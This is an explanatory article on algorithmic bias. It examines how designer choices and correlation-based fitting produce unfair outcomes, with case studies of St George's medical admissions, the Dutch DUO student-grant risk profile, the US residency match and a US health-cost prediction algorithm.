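# How designers' values and the search for correlations bias algorithms, with or without intent

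## What bias in an algorithm means

An algorithm is biased when it systematically and unfairly disadvantages some people or groups. Banks use algorithms to help decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and courts use them to estimate who will commit another crime. Researchers and journalists have found that some of these systems treat people worse along lines of race, sex or class, often without any instruction in the code to do so. The cause is disputed. Designers may have built their own values into a system, or a program may have searched past records for patterns and found some that stand in for race, sex or class. Either can happen with or without intent.

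Concern about bias in algorithms is older than machine learning. Abeba Birhane's 2026 entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped computerise the Bank of America in the early 1950s and came to think that such systems let large institutions entrench existing hierarchies. In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosopher Langdon Winner argued against the idea that technology is neutral. Wide public attention came later, notably in 2016, when the news site ProPublica investigated software that American courts use to predict reoffending.

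### A loan score, written and fitted

Here, an algorithm means a fixed set of rules for a task, roughly the sense that the philosopher Catherine Stinson adopts in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022). Some people use the word for pure mathematics, and nobody thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 is biased. Others use it for an entire operation, such as a police force's face recognition programme, which almost everybody accepts can be biased. Much of the disagreement over whether algorithms can be biased comes from people switching between these two meanings.

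Suppose a small lender uses an algorithm to score applicants and lends to anyone with 80 points or more. The algorithm uses two features, or pieces of information about a person: whether the applicant missed a bill payment in the past year, and whether they moved house in the past two years. Each feature has a weight, which is how much it raises or lowers the score. In one version, a loan officer picks the weights. She thinks missed payments matter a great deal and moving house doesn't matter, so everyone starts at 100 and loses 50 points for a missed payment and none for a move.

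In the other version a program works out the weights from 100 past loans. These past cases are the training data. The target, meaning the quantity the algorithm is there to predict, is repayment. Each record carries a label, the recorded value of the target for that one case: 100 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The program looks for a starting number and two weights that bring the scores as close as possible to the labels. It measures closeness by taking the gap between score and label for each loan, squaring it, and adding up the squares; the smaller the total, the better the fit. For the invented records in the table, the best fit is

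score = 96 − 40 × (missed a payment) − 20 × (moved house),

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Missed a payment | Moved house | Repaid, out of 25 loans | Officer's score | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 24 | 100 | 96 |
| No | Yes | 19 | 100 | 76 |
| Yes | No | 14 | 50 | 56 |
| Yes | Yes | 9 | 50 | 36 |

The two versions disagree about the people in the second row, who paid every bill and moved recently. They get a loan under the officer's rule but not under the fitted rule, although 19 out of 25 people like them repaid. Nobody at the lender decided that movers are bad risks. The weight is −20 because moving house and failing to repay went together in these records, and it would be the same whether the movers had lost their jobs or their landlords had sold up. A correlation search finds features that go together with the target, whatever the reason.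 Danks and London (2017) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that regression, the family of methods to which this fit belongs, gives some weight to any feature that has a statistical association with the target once the other features are in the sum.

Now suppose that most recent movers come from one ethnic group. Moving house would then be a proxy, a feature that indirectly carries information about a protected characteristic. The law restricts unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, which are traits such as race or sex.

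People still made many choices in the fitted version. They chose repayment as the target, thought to ask about house moves, kept the records and set the bar at 80. They all count as designers, a word that covers anyone who decides what the algorithm does, including programmers, clients, managers and labellers. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) describes the same procedure at universities that try to predict which students will succeed. The universities collect past cases, fit a model to them, and use its predictions to guide admissions or support. Real systems may use thousands of features and formulas too complex for anyone to read, but they have the same parts.

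### Error and unfairness

"Bias" was once a neutral word. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace it to an Old French word for a slant. It entered English through the game of bowls, where it referred to the lopsided weighting that makes a ball curve. The statistician Ronald Fisher later used it for the gap between an estimate and the true value. Of the 189 research papers on AI bias that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 155 (82%) gave no working definition of the word beyond a technical one. So two researchers who both report "bias" may have measured different things.

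Danks and London propose defining bias as deviation from a standard, and say that whoever alleges bias should name the standard. Statistical bias is a systematic departure of estimates from the true value. If the lender's 100 records all came from a town whose main factory had just closed, the fitted scores would be too low for applicants elsewhere. Moral bias is departure from a moral norm. The statistical bias in the scores does not by itself show whether the lender has treated any group unfairly.

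Statistical bias can occur without moral or legal bias, and vice versa. Danks and London note that in the United States, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population, but whether either reflects a wrong depends on how it came about and what a just distribution would look like. A designer may also leave out a feature that improves prediction because the law forbids its use, accepting less accurate scores, and therefore statistical bias, to meet a legal standard. Danks and London also imagine designers of a health-care system who deliberately train it on data showing the distribution of care they want to see, because the existing one is unjust. Designers asked to remove bias therefore need to know which kind is meant.

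### Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition

Most of the literature on the moral kind of bias goes back to Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. It discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns an undesirable outcome, on "grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". Their example is an automated credit adviser, which is biased if it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames but not if it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills.

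Friedman and Nissenbaum count a system as biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, and they illustrate each condition with a case that fails it. In the first, a hypothetical, a random glitch corrupts the credit record of an applicant with an ethnic surname, and the applicant's rating drops. The result is unfair, but the system is error-prone rather than biased, because a repeat of the glitch would be no more likely to affect the same person or group. In the second, from the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missiles relied on an internal clock to predict where incoming Scud missiles would be, and a software fault made the predictions less accurate the longer the system ran. The fault contributed to the deaths of 28 Americans at Dhahran. The error was systematic, but Friedman and Nissenbaum do not count it as bias because it involved no unfairness between people.

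Two cases from Stinson show that whether alphabetical sorting counts as bias depends on the outcome. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start, so this sorting meets the definition. Stinson also once supervised an examination in a hall for students at the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. The sorting was much the same, but it doesn't meet the definition because the hall had the same desks, light and paper as every other and nobody was worse off.

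Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition does not mention intention, so a system that systematically and unfairly denies people goods is biased even if everyone who worked on it meant well. The definition also does not specify which grounds are "unreasonable or inappropriate". The lender can argue that a repayment rate of 76% for movers, against 96% for others, is an excellent reason to treat movers differently, while a mover who has never missed a bill can argue that other people's defaults are no reason to refuse her. Much of the later disagreement is about which grounds qualify.

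They also sort bias by its source:

- *Preexisting bias* is there before the system is, in society at large or in a person with influence over the design. A client might put racial prejudice into the specification for loan software. Friedman and Nissenbaum remark that such bias can enter through conscious effort, or unconsciously and despite the best intentions.
- *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the machine or from flaws in the design. A small screen hides some of the options, a random number generator is not really random, or a programmer has to turn a vague human concept into an exact quantity.
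- *Emergent bias* appears once people use the system, usually some time after the design is finished, because the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected. Written instructions put people who cannot read at a disadvantage.

### Where the bias sits and who answers for it

Newer systems can be hard to sort into these three kinds of bias. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected jolts during car journeys and reported them so that a city could send repair crews to the worst roads. Wealthier districts had more smartphones, so they sent more reports. Stinson asks which of the three kinds of bias this is. There is a case for each, because phone ownership was already unequal, the app depended on a particular technology, and the designers had misjudged their users.

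Stinson proposes asking separately where in a system the bias is located and who, if anyone, is responsible for it. Bias can arise when people choose the problem, collect data, design the algorithm, build the model or use the result. Responsibility ranges from deliberate discrimination through recklessness and negligence to accident. Knowing one answer does little to settle the other. For example, officials who draw election districts to weaken some people's votes may use flawless data. Face-analysis software has performed worst on Black women because few of them appeared in the training pictures. This locates the bias in the data, but Stinson attributes the shortage to the make-up of a whole research field and doubts that individual researchers are to blame.

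The students' slogan came from a case with a different source of bias. When Britain cancelled its A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the authorities used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. It tied each pupil's grade so closely to the school's past results that pupils could not receive the top grade if no one at their school had ever earned it. The adjustment lowered grades on average for pupils at state schools in poor areas and raised them for pupils at private schools. Because the records of past results were complete, Stinson locates the fault in the model, which used a school's history to limit each pupil's grade. She thinks the designers probably just failed to consider that a brilliant pupil might attend a weak school.

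Much of the public argument confuses the question of where bias is with the question of who is responsible for it. In June 2020 a picture circulated showing that a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that such systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Even if he was right about where the bias was, that leaves open whether the people who picked mostly white photographs should have known better. The familiar choice between "biased data" and "biased people" also confuses the two questions, since data can contain bias and people may be responsible for it. In the loan example, the −20 for moving house came from the past loans, and the manager who approved its use may still be at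 fault. Stinson's earlier *Algorithms are not neutral* (2021) adds the practical worry that considering only data and people makes clean data and good intentions seem sufficient, when the design of the algorithm can also produce bias. She admits that the two questions are hard to separate in messy real cases.

### Three views of the matter

One view is that designers introduce the bias, because they decide what a system is for and what counts as success. Winner argued along these lines. Fazelpour and Danks hold that developers build values into an algorithm when they choose the measure it is judged by. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin goes furthest, arguing that bias against racial minorities is often a built-in feature rather than an accident.

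LeCun and many other AI researchers say that algorithmic bias comes from the data, a view summed up by the slogan "bias in, bias out." A program that searches an unequal society's records for correlations will find and reproduce that inequality, even if none of its designers wanted it to.

Others hold that a procedure is not biased if it applies one standard to everyone and predicts accurately, even when some groups come out worse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* presents their views, the philosophers closest to this position are Brian Hedden and Benjamin Eva. Hedden requires that a given score indicate the same likelihood of the predicted outcome in every group, but he calls this only a necessary condition of fairness. Eva requires that average scores follow the real difference in rates between groups.

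## Rules and weights that designers set by hand

Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that bias can come from a program's designers. He called the programmer a "lawgiver" because a computer follows the programmer's rules exactly, every time. Those rules depend on how the programmer pictures the problem, including which facts matter, which to leave out, and what a good answer looks like. If that picture includes a prejudice or a careless assumption, the computer applies it to everybody.

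The loan officer in the earlier example had a rule that took 50 points off for a missed payment. If she met an applicant who had missed one bill while in hospital, she might waive the penalty. The program will apply it anyway, because she didn't have such cases in mind when she wrote the rule. She may also have had a colleague who cared less about missed payments, but once the lender runs every application through one program, her rule applies to all of them and the colleague's view no longer has any effect.

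Weizenbaum thought bias could also come from the people who choose a program's data. He also worried about large programs that teams patch over many years. By the time such a program is in daily use, its original programmers have often left and nobody remaining understands all of it, so no one can explain the rules it still applies to people. Both problems appear in two well-documented cases, one at a London medical school and the other at the Dutch agency that pays student grants.

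### St George's Hospital Medical School

Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, helped grade its applications. In the 1970s he began writing a program to do the initial screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, this stage eliminated about three-quarters of the school's 2,500 yearly applicants, while about 70% of those interviewed received an offer. Franglen mainly wanted to automate the screening because it took a lot of staff time. He also hoped a program would make it fairer by holding every applicant to the same standard, since assessors graded differently from one another.

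He studied how he and his colleagues graded applicants, wrote rules that imitated their grading, and kept changing the rules to bring the results closer to the panel's grades. In 1979 both the program and the assessors graded that year's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

The national application form had no question about race, so Franglen's program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", and gave worse scores to the second group and to women. Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, recalls in his blog post *A Racist Episode* that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When some staff later questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules came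 from records of past admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

Collier found out by chance in November 1986. He walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and noticed questions on the screen about sex and ethnicity. He asked Evans to enter one candidate as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When he had Evans change the same candidate to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, so the candidate would get an interview with 19 but be rejected with 37.

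Nothing else about the candidate had changed, so those two entries account for the whole gap of 18 points. According to IEEE Spectrum, the official inquiry later found that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score and that being a woman took off three on average, which also adds up to 18. On Collier's screen the points were added to a score where low was good, but the amounts match. Since three was only an average, the exact match may be partly luck.

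Evans had raised the problem inside the school in 1984, but his manager told him to keep it confidential "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", according to an internal memo that Collier quotes. Franglen walked in while Collier was looking at the screen, and answered "It used to be worse" when Collier told him that the program was illegal and had to stop at once.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's law on race discrimination. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and four days later a minister told Parliament, in an answer recorded in Hansard (1988), that the school accepted the allegations as proven. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview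 purely because of their sex or race. If they had interviewed as well as other applicants, about 40 of them a year would have been offered a place. The commission found that many staff did not know what was in the program, and that those who did had failed to report the bias. It decided against serving a formal notice on the school, and the school offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

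### Franglen's values or the panel's

*A Blot on the Profession* emphasises the 90 to 95% figure and argues that Franglen's software added no prejudice of its own, but was "merely reflecting that already in the system". A good deal of evidence supports this. Franglen built the rules by imitating the panel. Collier, who had every reason to blame him, writes that many of the staff were racist and sexist and that the program replicated their behaviour. St George's also compared well with most other London medical schools. Of its students, 12% had names that sounded non-European, against 5% at the Westminster Medical School.

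But the agreement figure is weak evidence of how the panel treated race and sex. If it means the share of applicants whom the program and the panel graded alike, they differed on 5 to 10%, or 100 to 200 people out of 2,000. The penalties for race and sex denied at most 60 people an interview. The agreement could therefore be that high whether the panel penalised foreign names as much as the program did, less, or hardly at all. Franglen's statement that he took the rules from past admissions is better evidence, though he had an interest in saying so.

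Franglen made some of the decisions himself. He took the panel's past grades as the standard to match, but nothing forced him to copy every habit he found in them. An assessor may react to a name without noticing, but someone who writes a rule to sort surnames into Caucasian and non-Caucasian, and then attaches points to the result, has to know what he is doing. "It used to be worse" could mean that earlier versions of the program had larger penalties or that the human panel had been harsher, but either way Franglen knew that the program treated these applicants worse.

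The program also made the bias uniform. Before, an applicant with a foreign name might have been given a fair-minded assessor. After 1982, the consistency that Franglen wanted meant that the program penalized every such applicant in the same way. One benefit was that Collier could test for bias by changing two entries on a screen and seeing how the score changed, which nobody can do with a committee. According to IEEE Spectrum, discrimination was common in British universities at the time, and St George's was caught only because it had put its bias into a program.

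Most likely, the prejudice came from the panel, which included Franglen, and he and then the school chose to preserve it. The committee that approved the program and the managers who kept quiet about it also count as designers, so the St George's case supports the view that designers put the bias in, as long as "designers" doesn't mean just a lone programmer with private opinions.

### The Dutch student-grant profile

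The program at St George's used race as a feature, although it had to be inferred. The Dutch case is harder because nothing in the algorithm referred to ethnicity.

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. The agency that pays the grants, known by its Dutch initials DUO, used an algorithm from 2012 to 2023 to decide whom to suspect. It gave each student a risk score from three features: type of education, age, and distance between the student's registered address and the parents' home. Staff then used the scores to help choose whom to investigate, usually with an unannounced home visit. The full scoring tables are in Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*. The formula is

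risk score = education factor × (age-and-distance points + correction).

The education factor is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the next two, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The correction is zero for anyone under 21. It can raise the scores of older students who moved to their address when they were younger. A score of 60 or more counts as high risk, and 80 or more as very high. These are some of the scores for students aged 19 or 20:

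| Distance from parents | Age-and-distance points | Lowest vocational levels (× 1.2) | University (× 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same postcode, different address | 110 | 132 | 88 |
| 5 to 10 km | 65 | 78 | 52 |
| 10 to 20 km | 40 | 48 | 32 |
| More than 50 km | 20 | 24 | 16 |

If two 20-year-olds each live six kilometres from their parents and differ only in their type of education, the one at vocational college scores 78, which is high risk, and the one at university scores 52, which is medium risk.

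### Where the DUO weights came from

Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) reports DUO's reasons for using the three features: younger students leave home less often, students with an address near their parents' are more likely to be living with them, and students at lower levels of education, in DUO's estimate, also live at home more often. These are beliefs about who lives with their parents, but the profile was meant to find students who falsely said they had moved out. A claim to have left home may be more suspect when it comes from someone in a group that seldom leaves, but that is a further assumption that needed checking.

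It is hard to establish how far anyone checked the profile. DUO commissioned an investigation from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Its report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing prejudice"), traces the profile to a pilot scheme in the Twente region, where DUO's predecessor and local benefit-fraud investigators worked out what to look for. They relied on experience and common sense and searched lists of students by hand for patterns, such as families who registered their children at each other's addresses.

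Designers chose the three features by hand, but the weights came from data. In 2010 DUO used the records of 934 students to work out how much each feature should count and how to combine them. The documents don't explain how DUO did the analysis or assembled the comparison group. Algorithm Audit warns that if staff picked that group by hand, the kinds of students they already suspected could be over-represented, get higher weights, and then attract still more suspicion.

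There is some reason to fear this happened. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that the consultants PwC, who investigated for the education ministry, found that people knew as early as 2010 that DUO's staff mainly picked vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for home visits. If the 934 records came from visits like those, the weights reflected the staff's suspicions. Without the documents, nobody can confirm it or rule it out. The justification for the rules had been lost, which is close to what Weizenbaum feared, even though this program was small enough for its rules to fit on a page.

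Better data came later, when DUO had investigators check random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, so the results did not depend on whom the staff suspected. Algorithm Audit used the samples to test the profile and found that some of the distance bands correlated with misuse of the grant. It found no adequate support for age, and found some for type of education in 2014 but none in 2017. However, the samples are small for this purpose. Misuse turned up in fewer than 4% of cases, or roughly 14 students in the first sample and 11 in the second, so a real difference between colleges and universities could easily go undetected. The results suggest that DUO had little evidence for two of the three features it used for 11 years.

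Checks that started from the profile found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014, about ten times the rate in the random sample. DUO could cite this as evidence that the process as a whole worked, but it does not show that any particular weight was right, because the result also depended on the staff who chose among the students on the list.

### Who got the visits

DUO held no data on ethnicity, but in May 2024 the national statistics office supplied figures by group. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses them to compare students of Dutch origin with students who had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. The second group made up 22% of the 248,650 students who received the grant in early 2014. The profile labelled these students high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff picked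 them for a home visit 6.2 times as often. These students were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that turned up no misuse.

The profile contributed to this through proxies. Students with a non-European background were more often at the lowest vocational levels and more often lived near their parents, and both raised the score. Holstege and colleagues had a program cluster the 2014 students by the three features alone, without information about origin. In one cluster, with many vocational students living close to home, the profile rated 50% as high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In another, made up entirely of university students, most of them living far from home, the figures were 3% and 10%.

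Yet the jump from 2.0 to 6.2 came after the algorithm had finished, when DUO's staff chose whom to visit. They went through the lists by region, starting with the highest scores. They had written instructions to skip student houses and to look closely at students who lived near their parents and young students who lodged with relatives. Algorithm Audit found that among students the profile had rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked as those of Dutch origin. Among students rated low risk, they were 1.8 times as likely. The high-risk group covers scores from 60 to 180 points, so differences in score could explain some of its larger gap, but the gap in the low-risk group is hard to explain that way.

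The cause seems to be partly that DUO counted distance twice, once in the score and again in the instructions. Algorithm Audit calculated that in 2014, students in the same postcode as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average and were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit. Staff could also see each student's name on the list. DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024) reports that PwC concluded staff had contributed to the disparity, for instance by checking more in areas where many immigrants lived. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials, but it did not investigate how the disparity in their choices arose.

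The hand-set weights explain a doubling, and the human selection that followed explains more, so better weights alone would not have solved DUO's problem. Someone who blames designers can still fairly answer that people wrote the instructions too.

This evidence doesn't show whether students with a migration background cheated more. DUO found a lot of misuse among them, but it also scrutinized them much more, and Algorithm Audit considers the random samples too small to settle the question.

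### Warnings and redress

The profile scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023. Almost 27,000 got a home visit, DutchNews reports, and DUO accused almost 10,000 of fraud. DUO had several chances to notice the problem. It did not change the model in response to what people knew in 2010 about non-Dutch surnames. A few years later it saw "a certain bias" in the reports of the outside inspectors who made the visits, and again apparently did nothing, Erasmus Magazine reports. Some DUO employees and some lawyers had also raised concerns, according to Amnesty International.

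After a childcare benefits scandal in which the tax authorities had used non-Dutch nationality as a feature in a fraud algorithm, DUO checked its own profile for direct discrimination. It found none, which was correct for ethnicity because the formula included neither nationality nor migration background. DUO seems never to have checked for indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The three features had been public since 2012, but Algorithm Audit found no record that parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about using them.

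In June 2023 journalists asked lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO. Of 376 clients, 367 had a migration background. The education minister immediately stopped DUO from using the profile and had it choose students at random instead. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, and later announced €61 million in compensation. That November the minister promised that DUO would reverse every decision it had based on the profile. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a Dutch state commission has since criticised DUO for not looking properly into alternatives to the algorithm, and wants the government to check people at random or check everyone.

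Algorithm Audit found no evidence that anyone at DUO meant to discriminate. "Values" may be too strong a word for what the designers put in. Their hunch about which students lie became the rule for students across the country. Weizenbaum's argument still applies, since it covers assumptions as well as prejudices.

### The hospital matching program

Franglen imitated old grades, and DUO took its weights from old files, so the bias in both cases could be blamed partly on past data. Friedman and Nissenbaum discuss a program whose bias cannot be explained that way, because it learned nothing from the past.

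New doctors in the United States get their first hospital jobs through a central match, now called the National Resident Matching Program, which has run since 1952. Students rank hospitals, hospitals rank students, and a program pairs them. Friedman and Nissenbaum borrow a small example from Williams, Werth and Wolff's *An Analysis of the Resident Match* (1981). There are two students and two hospitals, each hospital has one job, and their wishes conflict as sharply as possible:

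| | First choice | Second choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student 1 | Hospital A | Hospital B |
| Student 2 | Hospital B | Hospital A |
| Hospital A | Student 2 | Student 1 |
| Hospital B | Student 1 | Student 2 |

The original program first looked for a student and a hospital that had ranked each other first, but there are none here. It then looked for a student whose second-choice hospital had ranked that student first. Hospital B is Student 1's second choice and ranked Student 1 first, so they match. Student 2 and Hospital A match in the same way, so both hospitals get their first choice and both students get their second.

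If designers swap the two sides in that second step, the program goes down the hospitals' lists before the students'. It matches a hospital with its second-choice student if that student ranked the hospital first. Student 1 is second on Hospital A's list and wants Hospital A most, so they match. Student 2 and Hospital B match for the same reason. Both students now get their first choice, even though only the order of the search has changed.

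Both results are acceptable because both are stable, which means that no student and hospital would rather drop their partners and pair up with each other. In the first, Student 1 would prefer Hospital A, but Hospital A already has the student it wanted most and won't switch. The second is stable for the same reason, with the sides reversed. Whoever writes the program therefore has to choose which side to favour. Alvin Roth's *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (1984) showed that the real program favoured the hospitals. Its procedure gave the same results as one in which hospitals make the offers and students hold on to the best offer they have received, which produces the best stable match for the hospitals.

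The tilt is systematic by Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, since the students lose every conflict of this kind. Whether it is unfair depends on whether hospitals have a better claim to their first choice than students do. The lists can't settle that question, but the designers answered it by favoring the hospitals, perhaps without noticing.

The old rule also rewarded students for hiding some of their preferences. Suppose Student 1 lists only Hospital A. She rejects an offer from Hospital B, which then makes an offer to Student 2, who accepts it and gives up an offer from Hospital A. Hospital A then makes an offer to Student 1. Both students get their first choice because Student 1 left Hospital B off her list. This is risky in practice, because a student with a short list can end up without a job.

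Married doctors also complained about the match. Until the early 1980s, couples who wanted to work in the same place had to name one partner as the "leading member". The program placed that partner as if single, then removed from the other's list any job that was too far away. One partner could get an excellent position while the other got whatever was left nearby. There were few such couples when the match was set up in the 1950s. Friedman and Nissenbaum call this emergent bias because it became serious only as more women entered medicine.

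In the mid-1990s student groups pressed for a match that put applicants first, and the organisers commissioned Roth to redesign it. The new algorithm, which starts from applicants' preferences and lets couples rank pairs of jobs, came into use in 1998. Roth and Elliott Peranson describe the work in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999). They ran the lists from several earlier years through versions of the algorithm that favoured each side. Only about one applicant in 1,000, or some 20 people in a match of more than 20,000, would have got a different job.

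The two-student conflict requires a closed circle of people and hospitals who each prefer what someone else in the circle has. Such circles rarely form in practice, because students interview at only a few of the thousands of programs and list only those. At St George's, by comparison, up to 30 in every 1,000 applicants may have lost an interview because of the penalties.

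## What designers still decide when a machine learns the rule

A program can learn from past cases how many points to deduct for a missed payment. Its designers still decide what it predicts, which records it learns from, what information about people it uses, what counts as a good fit and what score a person needs. Barocas and Selbst, in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), go through this process step by step and argue that it can disadvantage protected groups without anyone choosing that result. The legal scholars Lehr and Ohm call their account astute on data collection but think it neglects many other stages.

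### The target

An employer who wants a program to find "good" applicants has to define "good" as something measurable, such as sales, supervisors' ratings or years in the job. Barocas and Selbst prepared *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) for the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. They point out that reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and that some definitions hurt protected groups more than others. If women at a firm have tended to leave sooner than men but sell just as much, a program that predicts years in the job will mark women down, while one that predicts sales won't. Barocas and Selbst add that designers who want to avoid such effects have to consider them at the very start.

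The best-known evidence comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, health systems apply such algorithms to about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used. They had its inputs, scores and target, which outside researchers rarely see for a commercial algorithm, and the patients' later medical records.

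The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance records, which covered age, sex, diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs. It did not use race. If a patient's score was at or above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically put them forward for the programme. From the 55th percentile up, it asked the patient's doctor to consider the programme for them.

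The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they chose each patient's total medical cost in the coming year as the target. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

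The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other likely reasons for the gap, including poor transport, demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Predicting cost accurately therefore meant underestimating how ill Black patients were, and anyone who checked the scores against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

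Cost was an ordinary target for the algorithm to predict. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other kinds of spending, so the most expensive patients aren't necessarily the ones who would benefit most.

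### Closing the gap and changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the problem with a simulation. They took the White patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not have selected patients this way in advance, because the swaps relied on each patient's race and on illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was predicting.

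They also tested what designers could have done by training three new algorithms that differed only in their target. They trained each one on two-thirds of the data, without race, and ran it on the remaining third. The table shows who scored in the top 3%. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
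| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the share was still well below the simulated 46.5%. The new algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones, so which algorithm is more accurate depends on which patients the hospital wants to find.

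Doctors had the final say over most patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with similar scores. At DUO, by contrast, staff made the disparity much larger after the algorithm had finished.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a target that combined health with cost, the gap fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build such improvements into a later version.

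New York's regulators also wrote to UnitedHealth Group in 2019. They wanted its subsidiary Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Researchers have since used the case to test ways of catching a bad target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool that used a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to identify the least biased of the three targets. A hospital could run such a check before adopting an algorithm, but somebody would first have to think of the alternative targets.

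### Labels and features

Labels are often somebody's opinion. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who rated disabled workers lower than colleagues who performed no better. A program trained on those ratings treats them as accurate. Testing it on more of the same employer's ratings won't expose the problem, because a model trained on tainted examples does well on the standard tests, as Barocas notes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*. Designers therefore have to decide whose past judgements to trust, as Franglen did when he used the St George's panel's grades as his standard.

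Designers also decide which features to collect. Many employers give a lot of weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, which they can learn for free but which may be a poor measure of the applicant's skills. Members of some protected groups are less likely to have attended famous universities, so employers overlook more of the good candidates in those groups. More detailed information would help, but collecting it costs money, and a firm that settles for the cheap feature accepts less accurate assessments of those groups.

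Sometimes designers leave out a useful feature. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how soon employees would quit. It dropped the feature because distance can be a proxy for race in segregated cities. Barocas and Selbst say that other companies have used distance to make the same prediction.

A designer who cares only about accuracy cannot always avoid these decisions by giving the program all the available data and letting it work out what matters. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can fail when the program predicts a stand-in for the outcome of interest. Courts, for example, want to know who will commit another crime, but the available records only show who was arrested.

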